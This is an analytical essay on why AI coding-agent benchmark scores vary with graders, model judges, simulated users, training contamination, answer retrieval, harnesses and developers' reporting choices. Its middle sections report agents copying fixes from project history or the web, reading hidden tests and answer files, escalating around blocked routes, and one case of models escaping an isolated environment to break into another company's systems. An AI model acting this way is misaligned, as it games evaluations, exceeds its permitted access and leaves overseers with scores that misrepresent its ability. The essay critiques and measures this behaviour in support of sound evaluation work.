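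When Aggarwal and Hu loosened the tests instead, 28 of the 30 submissions they studied changed rank, by up to ten places. Many systems on that leaderboard had nearly equal scores, so small differences in grading errors could reorder them. The submission that gained the most from the looser tests gained 27 more tasks, or 5.4 points, than the one that gained the least. A lead much larger than that would probably survive a correction for strict tests, at least among submissions like these.

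### Models as judges

When no script can check an agent's work, for example because the task is to write a report, many benchmarks use a language model as the judge. *SkillForgeBench* (2026), which tests agents that work from written guides called skills, had two judges grade the same runs on 50 tasks. These are the scores for completing the tasks without a skill, under the more lenient of its two scoring rules:

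| Model that did the work | GPT-5.5 as judge | Claude Sonnet 5.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.4% | 67.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 73.1% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 71.5% | 60.7% |

Changing the judge lowered the scores by 7.3 to 10.8 points and narrowed the gap between Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 from 5.3 points to 2.1, but the order stayed the same. However, if one table reported the score Sonnet gave Opus 4.8 and another reported the score GPT-5.5 gave Gemini, Gemini would appear to lead Opus 4.8 by 3.6 points.

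*ARE-bench* (2026), a test of research work, found a smaller difference between judges. Of the same 9,874 checklist items, a DeepSeek judge passed 8,110 and a Qwen judge passed 8,691, a difference of 5.9 percentage points. Most ranking changes were between neighbouring models. *ARE-bench* had no human verdicts for comparison, so its figures show how much the judges disagree but not which one is right. *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026), which uses tasks from real workplaces, found that stronger judges generally gave lower scores. The best and worst agents kept their places under different judges, while those in the middle moved, especially on visual work.

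The choice of judge matters much less when answers need little interpretation. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) regraded nine models' answers on cybersecurity tests, which include true-or-false questions, and two judges agreed on 99.6% of verdicts. GPT-5.4, one of the judges, was also one of the nine models tested. It scored only 0.22 points higher when it graded itself, the largest change for any of the nine.

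### Simulated users

In tau-bench and its successors, the language model that plays the customer controls what the agent learns and when. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) tested the same GPT-5.5 agent with seven models as the customer, on 375 tasks in four business areas. The agent's average score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%.

The range was widest on the 114 retail tasks, where the agent scored 58.8% when GPT-5.4-mini played the customer and 88.6% when Gemini 3.5 Flash did. Each pairing had only one attempt per task, but a 30-point difference on 114 tasks is far too large to be chance. A reader who didn't know which model played the customer could easily attribute the two scores to very different agents.

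Simulated customers that abandoned their goal, for example by ending the conversation too soon, reduced the agent's success rate by about 52 points on average. Much more often, simulated customers gave information before the agent asked for it, such as a name and phone number in the opening message. This mistake barely affected the score, but it made the task easier. In successful conversations, the agent got the same credit with about one fewer tool call on average.

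Jain and Sandhu tested only one agent, so their results don't show whether a different customer would change the ranking of several agents. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) also varied the customer for a single agent, the older GPT-4o, which scored nearly 9 points higher with one Claude model as the customer than with another. An agent that asks careful questions might lose its advantage when the customer volunteers everything, but checking this would require testing several agents.

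Simulated customers also behave differently from people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated customers with 451 people on the same 165 tau-bench tasks. The simulated customers gave more information at the start and objected less often when a conversation went wrong. Using the same simulated customer for every agent makes the agents' scores easier to compare, but the scores don't measure how well any agent would serve real people.

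## Answers remembered from training or looked up during the test

Even a faultless verifier passes both an agent that worked out a fix and one that copied it. Contamination means that the model saw the task or its solution during training. Answer retrieval means that the agent finds the solution while the test is running, for example on the web. CAISI, a US government centre within NIST that tests AI models, points out that retrieval can affect even a benchmark released after the model. CAISI calls retrieval "solution contamination", which makes it easy to confuse with contamination from training. The two need different remedies, because cutting off the network stops retrieval from the web but doesn't remove what the model memorized.

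### What models can recite

OpenAI's February 2026 report on faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified also describes an automated search for contamination. GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task. GPT-5 had the task's ID, description, tests and reference solution, and over 15 turns it tried to get the other model to reveal details that GPT-5 had not supplied. It could change the other model's instructions, rephrase the question or write the opening words of the reply. After each turn, a judging model rated the evidence of contamination from "none" to "strong". In the strong cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away. People reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

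All three models produced reference solutions or large parts of them. Gemini 3 Flash received only the ID of the Django task about usernames that end in a line break, and it returned the new pattern and the exact line numbers of the change. Like the merged fix, this pattern changed only the end of the old one, although Grosse's bug report had suggested changing both ends. Claude Opus 4.5 received the ID and a short description of a task from Astropy, an astronomy library. It named the right file and function and recited word for word the code that the fix removed, including a comment.

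Given one line about Django's login code, GPT-5.2 reproduced the two lines that the fix adds, which stop the login if the username or password is missing. OpenAI describes this as the exact reference solution, but GPT-5.2 put the lines in a different place, so a model that remembers a fix this well may still have to work out where it goes. The merged fix runs the check after Django has looked for the username under the site's own field name. GPT-5.2's version runs it before that step, so it could reject valid logins on a site that identifies users by email address.

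Nobody could deduce line numbers from a task ID, so these examples prove that the models had seen the material in training. They are much weaker evidence of how that exposure affected scores. OpenAI didn't publish how many of the 500 tasks produced strong evidence. GPT-5 also had the answer and 15 turns to elicit it from the model being tested, whereas an agent in a normal run gets a bug report and isn't prompted to recall anything. The probe can also underestimate what a model remembers, since a model that can't recite a fix may still remember something useful about it.

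### How much memory adds to a score

OpenAI first noticed signs of contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a new Django parameter, `edit_only`, that the task description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's private reasoning included the parameter's name and an estimate that Django had added it around version 4.1 or 4.2, and Django did add it in 4.1.

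These 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, so if GPT-5.2 solved all of them from memory, 6.2 points of its score came from memory. That is slightly more than the 6.0 points by which the best reported score had risen in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. The true effect could be smaller or larger, because GPT-5.2 may have guessed some of the solutions, and memory may also have helped it on ordinary tasks. OpenAI says it found evidence that models are more likely to solve tasks they have seen, but it gives no figure. It concludes that gains on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflect exposure during training, which is plausible, but the evidence it published doesn't fully support this.

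Anthropic tried to measure the effect for Claude Mythos Preview. *Benchmark Contamination*, hugobowne's summary of that model's system card, reports that Anthropic had a Claude model compare each patch with the reference solution and estimate the probability that the patch came from memory. The model counted identical code and distinctive comments as evidence, but not similarities that any competent programmer would produce. Anthropic then removed every problem on which any of the compared models looked suspicious. According to hugobowne's notes on SWE-bench, a cut-off of 0.7 removed 8% to 15% of the problems and narrowed Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. Mythos Preview kept a substantial lead at every cut-off.

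Memorised code therefore doesn't seem to explain most of that improvement. But this method checks for copied text, and memory can help a model without it copying much. In the `edit_only` task, for example, a model might remember only the name that the tests need and write the rest of the code itself.

A more direct check is to write new questions of the same difficulty. Anthropic did this for CharXiv, a test of reading charts from scientific papers, after finding most of the questions and answers in its training data. It altered 100 questions or images, and all three models it tested scored slightly higher on the altered ones. So having the answers in training data does not always raise a score. Nobody seems to have built a similar set for SWE-bench, where each equivalent task would need its own codebase, bug and tests.

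OpenAI also found contamination in SWE-bench Pro, but it was rarer and milder, and no model reproduced a complete reference solution word for word. OpenAI recommended Pro partly for this reason. Retrieval turned out to be a much larger problem on Pro.

### How agents find the answer

The answers to any benchmark built from old bugs already exist somewhere, including in the project's own history. Unless the evaluator deletes the record of later changes from the agent's container, the agent can search that record for words from the bug report and read the fix.

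An agent with web access can also look up the merged pull request on GitHub, or download a later release of the library and read the corrected code. Some websites host copies of the benchmark, including the hidden tests. Evaluators sometimes leave answer files in the container by mistake.

Retrieval seemed rare at first. In December 2025, CAISI reported searching its evaluation logs for SWE-bench Verified, which it had run with internet access so that agents could install software. OpenAI's o3 had used newer code to solve two of 498 tasks, and the other four models had never done so. CAISI estimated that at least 0.1% of attempts succeeded this way. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, it found four such successes, three by GPT-5 and one by o3, both among the more recent and capable models it had tested.

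Newer models more often recognise that they are working on a benchmark. Snorkel AI (2026) quotes from an attempt in which Claude Fable 5 noted that its task resembled a change already made to the public version of Immich, a photo application. The model then checked whether it had the network access to read that change.

### What happened when Cursor sealed the environment

In 2026, Cursor measured the effect on scores by having an auditing agent read 731 trajectories of Claude Opus 4.8 at max effort on SWE-bench Pro (Jain, *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*). The auditor saw the task description and the full trajectory but not whether the attempt had passed. It concluded that in 63% of the successful attempts, Opus had retrieved the fix rather than worked it out. In 57% of all trajectories, Opus found the merged change or the corrected file on the web and reproduced it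 almost exactly. In 9%, it took the fix from the project's history.

Some agents searched for a solution after finding a clue that one existed. One task came from a 2019 bug in jq, a tool for processing data. The agent couldn't reproduce the bug because the copy of jq in its container was newer than the fix. It inferred that someone had solved the problem and began to search for the solution. In another attempt, an agent obtained the hidden tests and wrote the exact error message they checked for into its code.

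Cursor then reran the models in a stricter harness. The harness replaced the project's history with a single saved version before the agent started, and restored the original only for grading. It also blocked network access except to software package registries. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

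The 63% and the 14.1-point fall measure different things. If the audited attempts are the ones behind the 87.1%, Opus 4.8 retrieved the answer and passed on about 0.63 × 87.1 = 54.9% of the tasks, and passed without retrieval on the other 32.2%. Suppose it would solve that second group again in the sealed environment, and that the tasks it originally failed stay unsolved. The share of the retrieved tasks that it could solve by itself is then

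(73.0 − 32.2) / 54.9 ≈ 74%

Opus 4.8 apparently didn't need to look up the answer on roughly three-quarters of the tasks where it did so. Keeping the original run and counting every pass that used a looked-up answer as a failure would give a score of 32.2%, which greatly understates what the model can do unaided.

Cursor published more results for SWE-bench Multilingual, with 18 combinations of model and effort. These are six of them:

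| Model and effort | Standard harness | Rank of 18 | Strict harness | Rank of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, max | 91.2% | 1 | 82.0% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, low | 79.5% | 8 | 74.4% | 14 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 9 | 71.6% | 18 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 79.0% | 10 | 75.2% | 11 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 77.8% | 11 | 74.4% | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, max | 76.3% | 15 | 76.1% | 8 |

Composer 2.5 dropped from ninth place to last, and Opus 4.6 rose from 15th to eighth though its score did not improve. Many of the middle scores are within a point or two of each other, so their exact order means little on a benchmark of 300 tasks. The change at the top is more informative. At max effort, Opus 4.8 led Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points in the standard harness but only 6.0 in the strict one, so more than half of the apparent progress between the two models disappeared when Cursor closed the leaks.

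Cursor's Composer 2.5 competes with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and Cursor uses the results to argue for benchmarks built from private code, such as its own CursorBench. However, Composer's score fell the most on Pro, so the study seems unlikely to be an attempt to make Composer look good.

Cursor's container images were also out of date. SWE-bench's maintainers had changed theirs to remove later history, with further repairs in early 2026, but Cursor had copied the images before that. An evaluator with current images should see less retrieval from history, but the repair doesn't prevent retrieval from the web, which Opus 4.8 used far more often. Cursor also saw more retrieval attempts when it prompted agents to keep working without stopping.

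Some of the fall could come from losing legitimate help, such as online documentation. But Opus 4.6's scores barely changed under the strict harness, so the harness itself probably doesn't lower scores much, unless newer models use documentation more.

### Why training can make it worse

During reinforcement learning, a copied fix that passes the tests earns the same reward as an original one, so a model can learn to search for answers to copy. Poolside saw this happen to its Laguna M.1 model. Adams, Patankar and Martin report in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that one training run gained about 20 points on SWE-bench Pro over a weekend. It reached roughly 64%, which would have put it first on the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models.

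The team became suspicious because the model had not improved similarly on other benchmarks. It found that the container images still held each project's later history, and the agent had learned to look there. Adams and colleagues found the same leak in Multi-SWE-bench and, to a lesser extent, in SWE-bench Multilingual. After they removed the history, agents tried GitHub, and after they blocked GitHub, agents tried web archives, package registries and other code-hosting sites. Not all of these attempts succeeded.

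Training may also explain a large drop in the score of Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Vaughan's *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* summarises a September 2026 paper by Chinese researchers who tested seven models with and without protections against retrieval. The protections gave each project a fresh history, hid answer files, blocked code-hosting sites and removed revealing details from the task's labels. With them in place, GLM-5.2 fell from 78.80% to 57.32%, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro barely changed, from 49.98% to 49.11%. This narrowed the gap between the two models from 28.8 points to 8.2.

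In the unprotected runs, GLM-5.2 opened local answer files on 103 tasks and found answers online on 49. According to Vaughan, Z.ai had acknowledged that the model learned during reinforcement learning to read protected files and look for hidden tests, and had added filters to discourage this. The researchers also repaired faulty tasks to create SWE-Bench Pro Verified, on which GLM-5.2 scored 59.51%. That edition is separate from Scale AI's SWE-Bench Pro V2.

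### Which models do it

Datacurve's audit of SWE-bench Pro, which compared its tests with those of DeepSWE, also looked for copied answers. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each took the fix from the project's history in more than 12% of the attempts Datacurve reviewed, or about 11 of 90 (three attempts at each of 30 tasks). In the conference talk *DeepSWE*, Shi (2026) gave higher figures of 25% for Opus 4.6 and 18% for Opus 4.7, which count all attempts to recover the fix from history, whether or not they succeeded. The Gemini models averaged about 1%, and Datacurve found no cases among the GPT models.

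Datacurve's figures for Opus 4.6 seem to conflict with Cursor's, since the model's score barely fell in Cursor's strict harness. Both can be right if Opus 4.6 mostly looked up answers to tasks it could have solved anyway. The two companies also used different harnesses and prompts, and 90 attempts are a small sample.

The GPT models lost their clean record in an audit by Superconductor, a company that sells a workspace for coding agents. *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench* (Rajendhran) reports the audit, which covered 339 attempts at a benchmark the company built from ten pull requests in its own code. The agent retrieved the real solution in 49 attempts and reused it directly in 32 of those. Versions of GPT-5.6 accounted for 16 of the 49, and xAI's Grok 4.5 for 20.

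After the company closed the leaks and repeated the affected runs, Grok 4.5 in Cursor's harness fell from first place to eighth, and Composer 2.5 fell from eighth to 16th. With only ten tasks, some of this movement could be due to chance.

### Remedies and what they cost

Superconductor deletes only the project history that came after the starting point. This takes little effort and leaves everything an engineer would have had at the time. Cursor replaces the whole history, which is simpler to get right but also removes old changes that can explain why the code looks as it does. After Superconductor's repair, only two agents tried to fetch the missing history, and its auditors found no sign of the real solutions in the new runs.

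Restricting the network causes more problems. Poolside had trouble when it blocked GitHub, because the software that sets up the agent and runs the tests also needed the site. Allowing only package registries, as Cursor did, lets agents install the packages they need. But registries also carry later releases that contain the fix, and CAISI saw o3 get a fix this way. The evaluator therefore has to control which versions an agent can download.

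Epoch AI can run SWE-bench Verified without network access because it installs everything beforehand. Some other benchmarks need network access. In one Terminal-Bench 2.0 task, the agent must download an online video of the text game Zork and extract the player's moves from it. Adams and colleagues describe an attempt in which GPT-5.4 instead searched for the moves on a website for people who try to finish games as fast as possible.

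Attempts to block models from looking up answers can also fail. The Center for AI Safety built its own repaired setup for SWE-bench Pro, but warns in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that stronger models may find ways around it. Rajendhran describes a much more serious case that OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed. During a test of hacking ability, OpenAI models escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the solutions.

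Evaluators can also tell agents not to look for the answer. Adams and colleagues added this instruction to the SWE-bench Pro prompt, and a version of their model that was especially prone to retrieving answers did so less often but did not stop. The instruction also lets developers fairly penalise an agent that copies a fix, because the agent has clearly broken a rule.

Instructions do little to stop a model from using answers it remembers from training. Endor Labs, a software security company, forbade agents to inspect project history on its own coding benchmark. It still flagged 38 cases of cheating when it tested Claude Fable 5, and 33 of them were memorisation.

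Reading the trajectories can reveal routes that nobody thought to block. CAISI gives several reviewer models the trajectory, the score and the intended solution. Each reviewer rates its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI counts a case if the average is at least 5. People then checked the successful cases that CAISI reported. CAISI acknowledges that this process can miss cases, and Adams and colleagues note that judges written to detect known tricks won't catch new ones. Evaluators still need sealed reruns, because an audit can detect retrieval but can't determine what the model would have scored without it. CAISI recommends that evaluators share their trajectories so that others can look for cheating too.

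Keeping tasks private protects against contamination and searches of the public web. But it didn't protect Superconductor, whose agents could reach the company's own repository. Outsiders also can't check private tests, which matters because auditors found many faults in the public ones.

The most expensive remedy is to write new tasks, as Datacurve did for DeepSWE. Datacurve pays programmers, many of them maintainers or core contributors to the software, to design changes that nobody has made to the real project. Epoch AI notes that the finished work never goes into the public project, so there is no merged pull request to find.

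The protection isn't complete, because a project's maintainers might later build the same feature, and the answer would then appear in the project's history. Datacurve's *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) reports that the company checked for this in June and found no such cases, but removed later history anyway. The new version also grades each agent's work in a fresh container, so tampering with the test software has no effect. Most scores moved by less than four points. The largest change was Gemini 3.5 Flash's 9.1-point rise, from 28% to 37%. Since Datacurve found no answers in the old histories, the score changes presumably come from its other repairs and from chance.

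New tasks can also contain errors. In *Auditing DeepSWE*, Kim (2026) ran the first version's 113 reference solutions against their own tests, and four failed. Kim couldn't establish whether the tasks were broken or the software around them had changed. In its revision, Datacurve repaired outdated dependencies and removed unreliable tests. Kim also confirmed that one task was original, but didn't check the originality of the other 112.

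DeepSWE's protection will probably weaken over time, because Datacurve publishes the reference solutions along with the tasks, and future models could train on them. Datacurve also sells training data for coding models, which gives it a commercial interest in how developers measure them. Even so, Artificial Analysis now uses DeepSWE in place of SWE-bench Pro in its coding index.

### When looking it up is part of the job

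Programmers often look things up, and an agent that finds a published fix instead of reinventing it has done something useful. Adams and colleagues give an example from Terminal-Bench 2.0, where an agent had to write a program that produces a certain image by simulating light. The agent found a small program for a similar problem on its author's website and drew on it. They decline to call this cheating, because recognising that a new problem resembles a solved one is an important engineering skill.

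CAISI answers that SWE-bench puts the agent in the position of a programmer who has to fix a bug before anyone else has. That programmer could read documentation and study similar code, but could not look up a fix that hadn't been written yet. Jain accepts that some tests should allow open access, but objects to using an open test to measure whether a model can solve the bug itself. This seems right. Opus 4.8's 87.1% accurately records how often the model could produce working code when a published fix existed for every task, but it is misleading as a prediction of how the model will do on bugs nobody has fixed yet.

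Most real work falls between the two conditions. A company that depends on public libraries will sometimes meet a bug that a newer release has already corrected. If a share q of its bugs have a published fix, and they otherwise resemble the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, Cursor's results imply an expected success rate for Opus 4.8 of

73.0 + 14.1q

percent. With a published fix for one bug in five, that is 75.8%, much closer to the sealed score than to the open one.

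## What developers report beside their scores

Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87.1% on SWE-bench Pro in an open environment and 73.0% in a sealed one. Readers of a results table would not know the environments differed unless the evaluator added a note. Developers put such notes in announcement footnotes, on separate methodology pages, and in system cards, which some call model cards.

Anthropic's April 2026 note on Claude Mythos Preview shows how much a developer can disclose. According to hugobowne's summary *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, the model scored 82% on that benchmark over 445 attempts, five for each of 89 tasks. Anthropic used the Terminus-2 harness at max effort and allowed one million tokens per task and 32,000 per reply. It guaranteed each container the recommended resources, capped them at three times that amount, and kept the benchmark's own time limits. With these details, someone with access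 to the model could repeat the test and rule out many possible causes if the result differed.

OpenAI had reported 75.1% for GPT-5.4 on the same benchmark, but hugobowne notes that that result used a specialised harness. So even a reader who knows exactly how Anthropic got its figure can't tell how much of the seven-point gap comes from the models.

### Notes from four developers

The methods Google describes in its notes have changed. For Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, Google used a harness on SWE-bench Verified that made several attempts and rescored them with the model's own judgement, so the result was a best-of-several score. For Gemini 3.5 Flash in May 2026, Google averaged five runs on SWE-bench Pro.

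Moonshot ran Kimi K3 at max effort and a temperature of 1.0, according to Tabbit's *Technical report offers many numbers, but cross-harness ranking is unsafe* (2026). Seawork's *Kimi K3 for Coding (2026)* adds that K3 ran in Moonshot's own harness, Kimi Code, while Moonshot's table gives each competitor's best result in any harness.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 generally takes competitors' figures from the competitors' own publications or from public leaderboards, though Anthropic ran some of the tests itself. The table lists these notes beside OpenAI's for GPT-6 Astra.

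| Model and month in 2026 | Harness | Effort and attempts | Competitors' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Terminus-2 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Max effort; five attempts per task | OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.4, from a specialised harness |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, May | Terminus-2 on Terminal-Bench 2.1; an internal version of Google's Antigravity on SWE-bench Pro | Five runs on SWE-bench Pro | Public leaderboard on Terminal-Bench, same harness |
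| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | mini-SWE-agent on Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Max effort; average of five trials | Mostly copied |
| Kimi K3, July–August | Kimi Code on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and DeepSWE | Max effort | Best result in any harness |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | OpenAI's own on ARC-AGI-3, with two changed settings | Best score at any effort level | At least one apparently copied |

Google's Terminal-Bench comparison is the cleanest of these because it includes competitors' results only from the harness Google used for its own models. Google's SWE-bench Pro scores are harder to check because outsiders can't run the internal version of Antigravity.

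Moonshot's rule favors competitors by using their best score from several harnesses but K3's score from only one. For DeepSWE, Moonshot also disclosed K3's score in a second harness. SemiAnalysis lists K3 at 67.5% in Kimi Code and 67.3% in mini-SWE-agent, a difference of less than one task out of 113. K3's score on that benchmark therefore doesn't depend on Moonshot's own software, and readers can compare it with other models' mini-SWE-agent scores.

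Public leaderboards often give more detail than a developer's table. Snorkel AI's entry for Gemini 3.7 Flash on Terminal-Bench 4.0 lists the score (11.2%), the margin of error (2.4 points), the effort level, the harness, the date, the tokens used and the cost of the run.

Developers increasingly report prices too. The results table in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* begins with the price per million tokens. But token prices are a poor guide to what a task costs. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra both list at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Yet Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that OpenAI puts Astra's cost on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at 5% of Fable's. Because the list prices are equal, this twentyfold difference must come mainly from how many tokens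 each model used.

### Copying a competitor's score or running the test again

A developer that copies a competitor's published score uses settings the competitor chose, which are probably favourable, but the two scores then come from different conditions. The developer can instead rerun the competitor's model under matching conditions, though it has little reason to spend weeks finding the settings that suit that model. According to the announcement quoted in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic compared Fable 5.2 with other leading models on the same harness for RoboDojo, which tests control of a simulated two-armed robot. Using the same harness is the better way to compare models, provided that it doesn't favour Claude.

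Terminal-Bench-Science shows how much the choice can matter. Its organisers ran both models in Claude Code and reported 30.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 21.4% for Fable 5 on their leaderboard. Anthropic's figures are 29.0% and 24.7%, according to gmagazine. The scores differ by only 1.0 points for Opus 5 and 3.3 points for Fable 5, but Opus 5's lead is 4.3 points in Anthropic's figures, half the 8.6 points on the leaderboard.

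OpenAI lists 52.6% for Fable 5.1 on this benchmark, the same figure Anthropic reports, so OpenAI presumably copied it. GPT-6 Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 12.0 points in OpenAI's table but by 28.1 points on Snorkel AI's leaderboard, which gives Fable a much lower score. Using Anthropic's figure made OpenAI's own model look less impressive, so copied figures don't always favor the developer that prints them.

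### One row in detail: Terminal-Bench 2.1

In June 2026, R&D World listed three Terminal-Bench 2.1 scores side by side: 88.0% for Claude Mythos 5, 84.3% for Claude Fable 5 and 83.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It took the Claude scores from Anthropic's system card and the GPT-5.5 score from OpenAI's launch materials. It labelled the GPT-5.5 score "with Codex CLI", the command-line version of Codex.

Agentpedia and Digital Applied report that Anthropic ran both its models in mini-SWE-agent at max effort and averaged five trials. GPT-5.5's score came from a different harness, and Anthropic did not rerun that model.

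**Mythos 5 and Fable 5.** This is the only valid comparison of the three. The models have the same weights and ran in the same harness at the same effort, so the 3.7-point gap can come only from the safeguards and chance. It measures how much the safeguards lower the score on these tasks and is not evidence of a difference in underlying ability.

The 20.9% of Fable's trials that passed to Opus 4.8 come to about 93 of 445. If Mythos 5 and Fable 5 did equally well on the rest, and d is the drop in the success rate on the trials that changed hands, then

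0.209 × d = 3.7 points, so d ≈ 17.7 points

Across the whole benchmark, Opus 4.8 scored only 5.3 points below Mythos 5. A drop more than three times as large could mean that Opus is especially weak on the flagged tasks, or that an agent does worse when it takes over another's half-finished work. Chance could also account for much of the drop. By the method in the section on random variation, a gap on 89 tasks with five attempts each is significant only if it exceeds a threshold between 3.2 and 7.2 points.

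The 4.6-point gap between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.5 reflects differences in both model and harness. It probably understates Mythos 5's advantage, because GPT-5.5 ran in the harness that OpenAI builds for its own models while Mythos 5 had little more than a command shell. The evidence is not strong enough to be sure of this. Even if OpenAI also averaged five attempts, readers would need the results for each task to interpret a gap of this size.

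The 0.9-point gap between Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 amounts to less than one task out of 89. The harnesses also differ, and Opus 4.8 did part of Fable 5's work. These scores therefore don't show which model is better at terminal tasks.

Moonshot's table for Kimi K3 gives different figures for the same benchmark: 88.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 88.3% for K3, 88.0% for Fable 5, 84.6% for Opus 4.8 and 83.4% for GPT-5.5. The 88.0% listed for Fable 5 is the score that Anthropic published for Mythos 5. Moonshot may have found a harness in which Fable 5 does equally well, or it may have used the figure for the version without the safeguards. K3 leads Fable 5 by 0.3 points if Fable 5's score is 88.0%, and by 4.0 points if it is 84.3%.

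### Which model took the test

Fable and Mythos are easy to mix up. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* lists Fable 5's SWE-bench Pro score as 80.3%, which is Mythos 5's score. Fable 5 scored 80.0%, a difference of about two tasks. Anthropic made a similar mistake in its system card, and two days after publication it changed "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in the sections on FrontierCode, CursorBench and AutomationBench.

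The same changelog corrects two other settings. Fable 5 had done best on Vending-Bench at high effort, not max, and the published BenchCAD runs did not use a grading change that Anthropic had described. Publishing corrections is good practice, and these are a reason to check the current edition of a card before relying on its settings.

Developers also test models before training is complete. The results in Anthropic's card are from the final versions of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unless noted otherwise, but outside testers may get an earlier version. METR (2026) based its September 23 assessment of Mythos 5.2 on an early snapshot, about seven weeks before the release. METR drafted the summary for Anthropic's system card, and Anthropic could review and edit it before METR approved the final text. METR says so at the top of the page.

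### Three ways to score a blocked task

Fable's safeguards rely on classifiers, separate AI systems that flag requests about certain kinds of cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. To compare the ways of scoring a flagged task, suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks and the classifiers flag 20. The strong model solves 68 of the 80 unflagged tasks, and the weaker model that takes over the flagged ones solves 12 of the 20.

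| Rule | Calculation | Score | What the score describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the weaker model's work | (68 + 12) / 100 | 80% | A product with fallback turned on |
| Count a zero | 68 / 100 | 68% | A product that blocks flagged requests |
| Drop the task | 68 / 80 | 85% | The strong model on unflagged tasks only |

If the strong model would have solved 16 of the flagged tasks without the safeguards, its unrestricted score would be 84%, which none of the three rules gives.

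Anthropic's Terminal-Bench score for Fable 5 follows the first rule, and so does the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* labels the newest model "Max, Default Fallback" and gives it 65 points on the index. This rule narrows the gap between a model's score and its fallback's, because the two do about equally well on the tasks passed to the fallback. According to the deeplearning.ai article *Behold Mythos!*, Fable 5 with fallback scored four points above Opus 4.8 on the index, with roughly 8% of tasks passing to Opus. If Opus performs the same either way and all tasks count equally, Fable's lead on the remaining tasks would be about 4 / 0.92 ≈ 4.3 points.

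In its own cybersecurity tests of Fable 5, Anthropic turned off the fallback so that flagged requests got no answer, and the classifiers stopped the model from making any progress. The test is meant to show that the safeguards work, so a score near zero is the desired result. The score does not measure the model's hacking ability, since Mythos 5 has the same weights and Anthropic considers it the strongest cybersecurity model in the world.

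The leaderboard for Agents' Last Exam drops tasks instead. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 there by 5.5 points and notes that Fable's result leaves out nine tasks that used a fallback model. The effect of the omission depends on the size of the benchmark. With n tasks in total, nine more successes could add at most 9/n to Fable's score, and

9 / n < 0.055 when n is at least 164

On a benchmark of that size or larger, the missing tasks could not reverse Astra's lead, even if Fable had passed them all. On a smaller one, they might. Dropping tasks for a single model also means that the two models are scored on slightly different sets of tasks. Terminal-Bench's maintainers avoided this problem in version 4.0 by removing, for every model, two tasks that models refused to do. Models still refuse some tasks in that version, and the maintainers list refusals among the main causes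 of errors.

The choice of rule matters most for ProgramBench. The deeplearning.ai article *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* shows a fallback rate of 100% on this benchmark, perhaps because rebuilding a program without seeing its code resembles the reverse engineering that hackers do. If every task triggers the classifiers, the first rule gives a score that depends heavily on Opus 4.8, the second gives zero and the third leaves nothing to score, so none of them gives a useful measure of Fable 5. Anthropic instead reported Mythos 5's result, which shows what the weights can do but not the performance most customers could get.

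OpenAI measured GPT-6 Astra's highest cybersecurity scores, including 100% on ExploitBench, without the safeguards it uses in its products, and it discloses this. This is the right method for a risk assessment because safeguards can fail. A security company that buys access to the ordinary model should expect weaker performance because those safeguards are on.

Such results become misleading when they appear beside scores from models with safeguards. On ExploitGym, a comparison table lists 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra, 30.4% for Fable 5.1 and 22.0% for Opus 5. Anthropic says Fable 5.1's safeguards aim to block the same risky exchanges as Fable 5's, and reports that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on this test. The 30.4% is therefore probably Mythos 5.1's score. If so, the comparison with Astra is fairer than the label makes it look, but a customer who bought Fable 5.1 because of that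 score would get weaker performance on these tasks.

Benchmarks can also exaggerate how often safeguards affect users. Anthropic's early data showed fallback in fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions, compared with 20.9% of the model's trials on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Mythos 5's score of 88.0% may therefore be a better guide to Fable 5 than Fable 5's own score for an ordinary programmer, but it would be far too optimistic for someone who works on security software. A developer can serve both readers by publishing both scores and the share of tasks that triggered the safeguards, as Anthropic did for this benchmark.

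### Which results a developer chooses to publish

Selection can mislead even when every published score is accurate. Suppose a developer compares its model with an equally good competitor on ten unrelated benchmarks. Each one has a 2.5% chance of showing a statistically significant lead for the developer's model, so the chance of at least one such lead is

1 − 0.975¹⁰ ≈ 22%

An announcement that mentioned only that benchmark would report a real measurement and still give the wrong impression.

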